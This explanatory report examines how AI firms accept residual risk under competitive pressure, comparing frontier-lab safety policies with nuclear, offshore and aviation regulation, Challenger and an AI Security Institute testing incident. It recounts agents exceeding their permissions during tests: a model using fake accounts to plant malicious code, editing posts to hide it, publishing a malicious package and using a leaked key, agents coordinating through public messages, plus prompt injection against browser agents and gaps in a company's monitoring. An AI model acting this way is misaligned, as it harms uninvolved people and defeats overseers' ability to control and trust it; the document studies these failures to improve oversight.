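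## How customer demand and competition enter the decision

While a firm pilots a product with 1,000 people, every other customer has to wait, and the sales team will push harder to end the pilot the longer it lasts. Customer demand can give the firm three reasons to release: the product would benefit its users, the firm loses revenue while it waits, and rivals may sell something similar anyway. A manager who warns that "the market won't wait" could mean any of these. Each reason requires different evidence, and not all of them should count in a decision to accept a risk.

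### Benefits to users

Suppose the invented firm wants its agent to pay bills from users' bank accounts. It estimates that this would save each of its million users two hours a year, worth $30 million in total at $15 an hour. Hidden instructions that redirect payments would cause an expected $9.6 million of harm a year. An engineer proposes a rule, enforced by ordinary code, that lets the agent pay only payees the user has already approved. The rule would cut the expected harm to $0.6 million a year.

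The firm may properly count the $30 million benefit, since people tolerate risks partly for what an activity gives them. That benefit is a reason to offer the feature, but it isn't a reason to leave out the rule, because users would save almost as much time with the rule in place.

The firm also has to check that the people who benefit are the people at risk. Saving a landlord two hours does not compensate a tenant whose bank details the agent leaks. Some benefits may be too broad to weigh in a safety decision. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, understands that it has no legal authority to weigh national needs such as "keeping the lights on", which leaves that trade-off to others.

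### Revenue lost by waiting

The engineers need three months to build the payee rule. A manager proposes launching now and adding the rule later, because the sales team forecasts $9 million of revenue from the feature in those months. The firm has chosen to apply the British test to financial harm, so it can refuse a safeguard only if the "sacrifice" is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The manager's case therefore depends on whether lost revenue counts as a sacrifice.

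The principles for cost-benefit analysis published by HSE, the workplace safety regulator, do not mention lost production. They count the additional human, physical and financial resources that go into a safety measure, which on a narrow reading excludes lost sales. ONR, the nuclear regulator, lets operators count lost profit, for example from shutting down a power station, but only the loss that the measure itself causes. If the station was going to close for maintenance anyway and the safety work adds three days, the operator counts only the profit lost in those three days. HSE could also address lost production, since it is reviewing the 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors (HSE, 2025).

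By ONR's reasoning, the manager's $9 million is too high. It is revenue rather than profit, and some of it would come from customers who will keep paying for the current agent while they wait. The payee rule would prevent $750,000 of harm a month, or $2.25 million over the three months.

| What the manager counts (invented figures) | Sacrifice | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|
| All forecast revenue | $9 million | 4 |
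| Revenue minus $3.6 million in running costs | $5.4 million | 2.4 |
| Profit minus $1.8 million that existing customers would pay anyway | $3.6 million | 1.6 |

The firm set its cut-off at 3. It could launch without the rule if the manager's figure were right, but under the corrected figure it has to wait.

The manager might reply that some customers will sign up with a rival and never come back. The profit lost this way is a real cost of the delay, but it is easy to exaggerate, and ONR warns against inflated costs. The firm can calculate how many customers it would have to lose for the manager's objection to hold. The sacrifice would have to exceed $6.75 million, so the delay would have to cost the firm another $3.15 million in profit. If each customer is worth $70 in future profit, 45,000 people would have to leave for good over a three-month wait. The firm can compare that number with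 how many customers it lost when its earlier products were late.

The manager could also point out that users would face the extra risk for only three months, but ONR does not generally accept a short duration as sufficient justification. The firm should also look for a partial measure, such as launching a version in which the agent fills in the payment and the user sends it. This would earn some of the revenue during the wait and so reduce the sacrifice.

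A firm can therefore count lost revenue when working out whether a safeguard costs too much, but cannot use it to raise its limit on acceptable harm or to justify removing protection. Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, reports in its *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) that operators have sometimes argued that higher profits more than make up for an increase in risk. NOPSEMA calls this "reverse ALARP" and, like HSE, rejects it.

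### The claim that rivals will sell it anyway

Suppose the firm's existing agent causes $2 of expected harm per user per year and a rival's causes $4. If the firm sells its agent to a million people, the expected harm is $2 million a year. If it withholds the agent and they all buy the rival's, the harm is $4 million, so withholding increases the harm. If only a fifth of them buy the rival's, the harm is $0.8 million, so withholding prevents $1.2 million. Withholding reduces the expected harm only if fewer than half would buy the rival's. A firm that justifies a release by saying customers would otherwise use a more harmful product therefore needs evidence of how many would switch, which a competitor's launch date does not provide.

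Even when the claim is true, it justifies less than managers tend to think. It could support releasing an agent that is safer than the rival's, but not omitting a reasonable safeguard, because the firm could reduce the harm further by including it. Every firm can also make the claim at once. If each of three firms cites the other two as its reason to release, all three release, and nobody finds out whether holding back would have worked.

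ONR does not let an operator count risks outside its own undertaking when it argues that it has done enough, but ONR itself may consider how a decision would affect risks elsewhere, such as at another operator's site. The same division would suit AI, because a regulator can compare all the firms and gains no sales by accepting a claim about risks elsewhere. The firm making the claim has less information and stands to gain sales if it is accepted.

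### OpenAI's competitor clause

AI developers have nevertheless written competition into their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the case in which another developer releases a model past one of its two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could significantly raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it:

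- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

How much the clause permits depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk. Suppose attackers get past a careful developer's safeguards 1% of the time and a careless rival's 20% of the time. The careful developer could relax its safeguards until attackers succeeded 19% of the time and still be more protective than the rival. An attacker who tried each model once would then succeed at least once 35% of the time, up from 21%, if the attempts were independent. That looks like a meaningful increase, so the clause should forbid it. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and its framework does not define how large an increase would be meaningful.

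Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this step. A rival's release could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause. However, OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

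### Anthropic's appendix on competitors

Anthropic's earlier policies also had an escape clause. According to GovAI, the clause in the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to act.

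Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if competitors were lax. Under its February 2026 policy, it starts with more modest requirements and promises to do more in certain situations, which it sets out in an appendix. "Highly capable" here means past the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
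| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

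Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has several close competitors and one of them is careless, which may well be the usual situation. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In February 2026 the company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. GovAI gives a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

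The new policy requires more openness in return. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies proceeding partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Does the least careful firm set the standard?

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The objection to such clauses is that if every developer's safeguards depend on its rivals', one careless firm can lead all the others to weaken theirs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

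Anthropic and these critics agree that the least careful developers have too much influence, but disagree about how a careful one should respond. Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause by one company alone, which might remove a cautious developer from the field while the danger remains. It is much weaker against a safeguard that takes two weeks to build. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to pause the general release of new advanced models also suggests that waiting is possible despite competition.

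Conditional promises can fail even between well-meaning companies. Suppose two developers each promise strict safeguards once they have strong evidence that the other has them. If neither publishes such evidence, both can stay lax without breaking their promises. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrations of safety that others can check, which would help, but one developer still has to act before seeing the other's evidence.

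Safety regulators usually compare a newcomer with the best existing practice. NOPSEMA expects a new offshore facility to leave no more residual risk than the best examples of good practice at comparable facilities. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard follows the same principle, but it applies only when matching the safeguard is not too burdensome.

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise the company would not follow in practice. They also accept that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Their judgement seems right for Anthropic alone, but the outcome for the industry depends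 on whether other companies copy the new openness too or only the weaker promises.

### How the decision passes to customers

A firm can also release sooner by leaving more of the decision to its customers. Warnings leave users to judge whether a task is safe enough to hand over. Permission settings let users decide which sites the agent may visit, while administrator controls let an employer's IT department decide for the whole staff. Contracts determine who pays when something goes wrong.

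Suppose the invented firm's contract limits its liability to a year's subscription, $240. If a hijacked agent sends $5,000 to a thief, the customer loses $4,760. The limit reduces the firm's losses from theft, and therefore its financial reason to prevent theft, without making theft less likely. If the risk register recorded only the firm's own losses, the risk would appear to have fallen.

HSE's withdrawn guidance on ALARP decisions covers risks that move from one group to another. For example, a company that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk protects people outside the site but endangers the workers who change the drums. Under the guidance, the company must subtract the added risk from the benefit, to the extent that it can control that risk. An AI firm that asks users to approve payments should likewise count the bad payments that users will approve. Users could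 approve most of the bad payments if they do no better than the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment.

Passing a decision to a customer is reasonable if the customer knows the size of the risk, can reduce it and is free to say no. A company's security team that has seen the attack success rates and can block websites comes close to meeting these conditions, but an employee whose manager has told them to use the agent does not.

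### What a careful buyer does

A company that buys an agent has to decide for itself whether to accept the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to limit what agents can access, or not use them, applies to these buyers. A buyer can often remove most of the risk by restricting a few people or accounts.

In a hypothetical accountancy practice with 200 staff, each person's agent reads four malicious emails a year, and 0.1% of the attacks succeed. For 195 of the staff, a successful attack costs the practice $500, so their combined expected loss is $390 a year. The other five work in finance and can make large payments, so a successful attack on one of them costs $100,000, and their combined expected loss is $2,000 a year. The practice can remove about 84% of the total expected loss by not giving those five people the agent.

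The practice can then restrict what the remaining agents do. It might allow them to visit only a short list of travel and supplier sites, give them an account that cannot open client files, and name a partner who accepts the leftover risk for six months. If the seller will not disclose its attack success rates or let an administrator restrict the agent, the practice should probably decline. Declining also has drawbacks, particularly if staff then use the agent through personal accounts that the practice cannot monitor.

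The buyer faces the same pressures as the seller. Its staff want the tool, it loses money while it decides, and a rival practice may already be using one. The earlier tests apply to these pressures too. Saving staff time is a real benefit, but a rival's purchase is not evidence that the agent is safe with client files.

### People who never agreed

Some of the people at risk have not agreed to take that risk. A user's inbox contains messages from friends, patients or tenants who do not know that an agent is reading them. If each successful attack on the invented firm's agent also exposes the bank details of 20 correspondents, and 1% of them lose $500 each, the attack causes another $100 of harm on average. The firm counts only the user's $500 loss in its register, so the actual harm per attack is a fifth higher than the firm's figure.

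AI systems have affected people and organizations that had not agreed to take part in tests. Claude models entered outside organizations' systems during misconfigured security tests, and Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer during AISI's test. If a misused model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would probably have had no dealings with its developer.

Competition does little to protect people who are affected by an AI agent but did not choose it. A firm has some commercial reason to look after its customers, who can switch to a safer agent, but a tenant cannot replace the agent a landlord uses. British safety law addresses this by giving employers duties to everyone their work endangers, and inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) check separately that risks to workers and to people outside the company are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An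 AI firm could likewise estimate the harm to users and to outsiders separately, and not let users' consent or convenience offset the harm to outsiders.

### Proposals to ease the pressure

A company that fears falling behind if it waits has reason to want a rule that makes its rivals wait too. On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

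In November, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require the leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

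A rule that binds every competitor reduces what a company loses by being cautious. The invented manager's best argument for launching early was that customers would leave for a rival and not return. If the rival also has to build a payee rule, customers can't get the product sooner by switching, and the loss from delaying stays near $3.6 million. Amodei's waiting period would similarly reduce what a company loses by slowing development, though it would not directly delay a release to customers. A US law would not bind developers in other countries, which is a good reason for the international effort that the employees want.

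Axios reported in December (*AI leaders beg*) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can bear fixed costs that would ruin small ones. A $20 million assessment would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

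The plan targets the leading developers, however, and Anthropic had already said in its February 2026 policy that regulators should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens. In March, GovAI had criticized Anthropic for doing less to promote regulation than its own argument about competition required, so the company would also have faced criticism for staying silent. A rule isn't necessarily bad because Anthropic might profit from it. The details matter more, especially who chooses the evaluators and whether a new company with an equally dangerous model could afford to comply. If the established developers controlled the testing, Sacks's charge would be hard to answer.

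## Does accepting residual risk make hazard seem normal?

A firm can set a limit on risk, have an executive sign off on the remaining risk and begin with a small pilot, and still become careless. After a year without a serious attack, its staff may come to see the hazard as a normal part of the product. Some critics think this is already happening in AI. They call it "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. It refers to the process by which departures from a safety standard come to seem normal.

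### How NASA came to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) traces the engineers' decisions about these rings over the years before the accident.

The anomaly appeared in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, when hot gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers had designed the joint to keep gas from ever reaching the rings, so any erosion departed from the standard. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found a likely cause in the putty that protected the joint. Their tests showed that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and the joint had a second ring as a backup. The engineers came to treat the erosion as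 an acceptable risk, and the shuttle kept flying.

O-ring erosion recurred on later flights without a disaster. Engineers compared each new case with earlier cases and their test results instead of with the original design. Some erosion came to seem normal, and only unusually deep erosion seemed to need explaining. When worse damage appeared in 1985, NASA formally made the problem a launch constraint, then waived the constraint before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

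The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to this reasoning. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because gas had once eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. But the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and Feynman took the damage as a sign that nobody fully understood the joint.

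On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the rubber. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their flight experience, but could not prove that the joint would fail below that. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and one of them signed a document supporting the launch. It was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off. The engineers had needed to prove the launch unsafe, whereas under the British ALARP test, a manager who declines a safeguard must justify that choice.

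Vaughan concluded that NASA and Thiokol had mostly followed their rules before the Challenger launch, although many people blamed managers for knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule. The two organizations had reviewed the anomalies, recorded their reasons for flying and obtained the required signatures. In Vaughan's account, pressure to keep flying mattered mainly because it shaped what seemed reasonable to the people involved. Signed forms therefore don't show that an organization has avoided normalizing a hazard, since NASA had them for each step.

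Vaughan's account shows how a standard can weaken while people follow procedure, but it can't show how often this happens. In many programmes, engineers analyse an anomaly, accept it and turn out to be right, but sociologists rarely write books about these cases.

### Rehberger's argument about AI

In December 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published an essay applying Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes its main claims, which form an argument with four premises:

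1. The output of language models is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what they read.
2. Companies nevertheless let this output trigger actions with serious consequences.
3. Things usually go well, and companies take this as evidence that their products are secure.
4. They then lower their guard or stop having people check the output, which eventually leads to a serious failure.

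There is good evidence that models are unreliable under attack. Better attackers got past Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards about one time in six, although its newer safeguards stopped nearly all the same attacks. Companies also clearly let models take consequential actions, since browser agents buy things and programming agents run commands.

The argument depends most on whether companies mistake luck for security. Rehberger thinks they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". NASA had made 24 successful shuttle flights before it lost Challenger. By the method for interpreting clean tests, 24 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight, yet Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of failure at about 1 in 100,000. A company would be making the same mistake if it treated a year without incidents as proof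 that its agent was safe.

Before Anthropic let its agents act without asking the user each time, it compared its classifier with human testers, so it was not relying only on a year without incidents. The testers fit Rehberger's description better than Anthropic did, because they refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Users may therefore come to treat a hazard as normal even while the company selling the agent is still measuring it.

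The prediction that lower vigilance will end in a serious failure is plausible, but a company can also remove human checks because it has found something better, as Anthropic argued for routine programming commands. An observer has to look at both whether a check was removed and what replaced it.

Willison had worried that people might not care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of it causing real economic harm. The events of summer 2026 are partly reassuring. Developers and testers paused work after models attacked outside organizations during security tests, even though the damage they reported was limited. But those cases made headlines because the models had hacked real targets on their own. They do not show that companies would react as strongly to a steady series of small thefts by hijacked browser agents.

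### When accepting a risk is not drift

Defenders of risk acceptance reply that every useful technology carries some risk. A rule that allowed no risk would ban cars, aircraft and most medicines. The FAA accepts a small chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, but this differs from normalization of deviance because the limit does not rise each time an aircraft lands safely.

The invented firm's vice-president accepted the agent's risk on the condition that no more than 1% of test attacks succeed. Suppose 1.3% of attacks succeed in a new round of tests. If the firm stops adding users until it has fixed the problem, the condition has worked. But a manager may point out that no customer has lost money for six months and propose a limit of 1.5%. If the vice-president agrees, the firm has relaxed its standard for the same reason NASA did. After two more increases of the same size, the limit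 is 2.5%, which nobody would have approved at the start.

Sometimes a firm has a good reason to loosen a criterion. Suppose it caps every payment at $50, so that a successful attack costs $50 instead of $500. The firm could then defend raising its limit on the share of attacks that succeed from 1% to 1.5%, because the average loss allowed per attack would still fall from $5 to $0.75. Six months without a theft is much weaker evidence that the danger has shrunk, since attackers may not have tried yet.

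Outsiders can look for drift by asking whether a firm set its criterion before seeing the results, whether it has loosened the criterion since, whether it counts near misses against the product, and whether it has ever refused a release.

### Criteria that came late or became weaker

Several developers of advanced models published capability thresholds before they had models that crossed them. These thresholds listed dangerous abilities, but none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. Anthropic opened the beta of its Chrome extension to more subscribers in November 2025 without announcing what attack success rate it required.

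Some criteria have also weakened. xAI's final policy omitted the thresholds in its draft, and Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds. An earlier change at Anthropic attracted less attention. Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic's original policy promised to manage the company's "plans and finances" so that it could afford to pause training. A later version left this out but kept the promise to pause. Pausing is much harder for a company that hasn't budgeted for it, so the promise to pause had become less credible before Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

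### Anthropic's change from promises to reports

Under its old policy, Anthropic would pause if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. Its February 2026 policy relies instead on Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, and a list of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

Besides Anthropic's argument about careless competitors, supporters of the change say the evidence rarely shows clearly whether a risk is high or low. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its models' help with weapons posed little risk. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Supporters also argue that some safeguards the old policy would have required, such as protecting models from theft by well-funded states, could take years to build. They think a company makes more progress when its goals are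 ambitious but achievable.

Critics reply that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Some people had supported Anthropic, or gone to work there, partly because they believed it would stop if its models became too dangerous. A report can describe a serious danger without preventing it, and the company writing the report profits from continuing.

The change does not meet HSE's rule for relaxing a control. Anthropic based its argument on what competitors would do, and did not argue that the danger had fallen or that the new arrangement would protect people better than carrying out a pause. But the change was not quite normalization of deviance. NASA's standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it, whereas Anthropic announced its decision and gave its reasons, so its critics were able to object at once.

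The new system could still drift if similar evidence led to milder conclusions in each new report. So far, Anthropic has instead raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". Readers can also follow some of its revisions. Anthropic (2026) published a risk document with its Mythos Preview model on 7 April and listed several corrections three days later. In one, it explained that the document's statements concerned failures like those seen in that model, not all future risks. Readers still can't tell which rating would lead Anthropic to withhold a model.

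### The incident at the AI Security Institute

One example comes from AISI, the British government's testing institute, which kept accepting a risk after its reason for doing so no longer applied. In late July 2026 it was testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do.

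On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in a single run.

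The most serious incident was Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a real software project using fake accounts. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

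A mistake in the instructions was part of the cause. In some runs, AISI had wrongly told the agent that the intended solution was off limits, which left it no permitted way to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This didn't require anyone to break a rule, and AISI notes that its settings were common practice in such tests. NASA's engineers had kept seeing the same damage and explaining it away, whereas AISI's staff had kept an old decision while the models changed. An expiry date on the decision or a fresh sign-off for each new model might have prevented that.

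AISI treated the near miss as a failure. It published its report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

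### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's first public statement was mild. The company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In three other cases, Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during misconfigured tests. A few days before the statement, the company had described those cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures.

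Anthropic later took a harsher view. In the worst of those other cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had first accepted the model's statement that it believed all this was a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. It now thought the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

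In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic replayed the run many times without a real internet connection. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might come to harm, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the edited record showed that its targets were real developers. A warning worked much better before the attack than during it, which is a good reason to block dangerous actions rather than rely on the agent to reconsider.

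Anthropic also made changes that disrupted its own work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that a test has a permitted solution, state what the model may do, and monitor each run in real time.

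The same document contains evidence of earlier drift. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems, recklessness and self-serving reasoning, in the system cards of previous models, but its checks before release did not show that they had become so severe. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. If, for example, nine warnings in ten are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 90% of the time and may not notice the harm from ignoring the tenth. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

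But Anthropic had acted without waiting for a disaster. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

The evidence from Anthropic's next release is more mixed. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic bypassed the institute (AISI) for the first time with this release. AISI's tests had just produced some of the most damaging evidence about an Anthropic model, so skipping them made it harder for outsiders to check whether the company had fixed the problem. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so Anthropic did not make a habit of skipping the tests.

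In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. These runs had no permitted solution and none of the usual safeguards, so 30% is not the rate in ordinary use. The comparison still shows how a baseline can shift. A 30% rate looks good next to 80%, but it is alarming if the standard is the original expectation that a model would not attack strangers at all. Anthropic rightly called the remaining rate concerning, since it had only partly fixed a known fault.

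### Problems that keep recurring

*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a comment on AISI's disclosure, begins with "It happened again." OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed similar incidents in July. NASA's standard slipped at the same stage, when an anomaly had recurred several times without a disaster.

OpenAI's models showed the same behaviour as Anthropic's. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. With its filters against hacking turned off, the model attempted unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI later released it. The filters may well stop such attacks in the released product, but its safety then depends on them more than the earlier models' safety did. NASA similarly relied on the second O-ring as damage to the first became more familiar.

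Companies also need to monitor their own agents. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that METR found gaps in the system OpenAI uses to do this. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise counting bad results even when the model might have "thought it was a game." Another reason to count them is that testers could otherwise use that excuse to dismiss almost every incident.

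### Whether anyone has refused a release

A company that has never refused a release may have an excellent product, or it may have a standard that any product would pass. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what result would have stopped a release. Mowshowitz asked this about Anthropic's biological tests.

Developers have sometimes held back their most advanced models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November, is stronger evidence that hazard has not come to seem normal, because the company is giving up sales. But xAI released Grok 4 even though it exceeded the thresholds in xAI's own draft policy.

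Companies also deploy models internally before anyone outside can use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using agents based on a new model more widely inside the company. The review gives someone an early chance to refuse. But the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only later, during monitored internal use, so the institute recommends that companies authorize such systems repeatedly rather than once.

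For browser agents, the nearest thing to a refusal was the small size of Anthropic's first pilot.

### The objection that nobody can justify the acceptance

The tests for drift assume that a developer can accept a risk properly if it has a fixed criterion and keeps to it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that any developer can do this yet for the most advanced AI. Their essay appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that gives its authors' own views. MIRI is a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

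A bridge collapse may kill many people, but engineers know it won't kill a billion. Some researchers argue that nobody can set a similar bound on the harm from advanced AI. They compare developing it to crossing a minefield, where walkers must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and also avoid those they can't yet detect. They find that developers' policies make some attempt at the first task, less at the second and almost none at the third.

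The policies mostly list foreseeable ways a model could cause a catastrophe and guard against each. Collman and colleagues argue that this confuses identified risk with total risk. Suppose a developer lists ten ways and cuts the risk from each to 0.01% a year, or about 0.1% in total. If there is also a 10% chance that it has missed one with a yearly risk of 5%, that adds 0.5% a year, five times the risk from the ten it listed.

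They find the same overconfidence in the wording. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose", because the original phrase implies that the tests catch every dangerous model. They also note that Anthropic promised in its policy to make a convincing case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand that capability well enough.

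Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, how reliable its safeguards are, how much residual risk it will accept, and how it arrived at these figures. They expect an honest estimate to be so high that development should stop, and they think this is why companies avoid making one.

Their essay covers policies published between December 2023 and March 2025, some of which have since improved. OpenAI now treats a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for abilities that tests fail to reveal. But the essay's central complaint still applied to all twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed later.

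Developers answer, among other things, that a precise number would mislead when expert estimates differ by a factor of hundreds. Collman and colleagues respond that a company should publish its uncertainty along with its guess and update both. They are right that this would be more useful than a word such as "low". From a range of 0.01% to 5%, the public would at least learn that the company could not rule out a one-in-twenty chance.

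The developers' stronger answer is that a careful company that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. This may justify continuing, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable to the people who bear it. Anthropic partly conceded this in August, when it wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible".

Collman and colleagues also ask how much residual risk OpenAI is willing to accept "on humanity's behalf". Better estimates of the risk would not settle who has the authority to accept it. An aircraft manufacturer works to a limit set by a public regulator, and its passengers choose to fly. People who could die in an AI catastrophe have made no such choice, and no government has set a numerical limit on the risk they face. If that risk is as low as the developers think, legislation could supply the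 missing authority. But a chief executive could not legitimately accept a risk as high as Collman and colleagues believe it to be.

### What other industries do about drift

According to Collman and colleagues, oil companies consider a risk unknown until the organization has formally recorded it, even if some employee is aware of it. After an incident or near miss, investigators try to turn unknown risks into known ones, and management must then either sign for each one or plan how to reduce it. This process would have suited Anthropic, whose staff had already seen milder versions of the behaviour that caused trouble in 2026.

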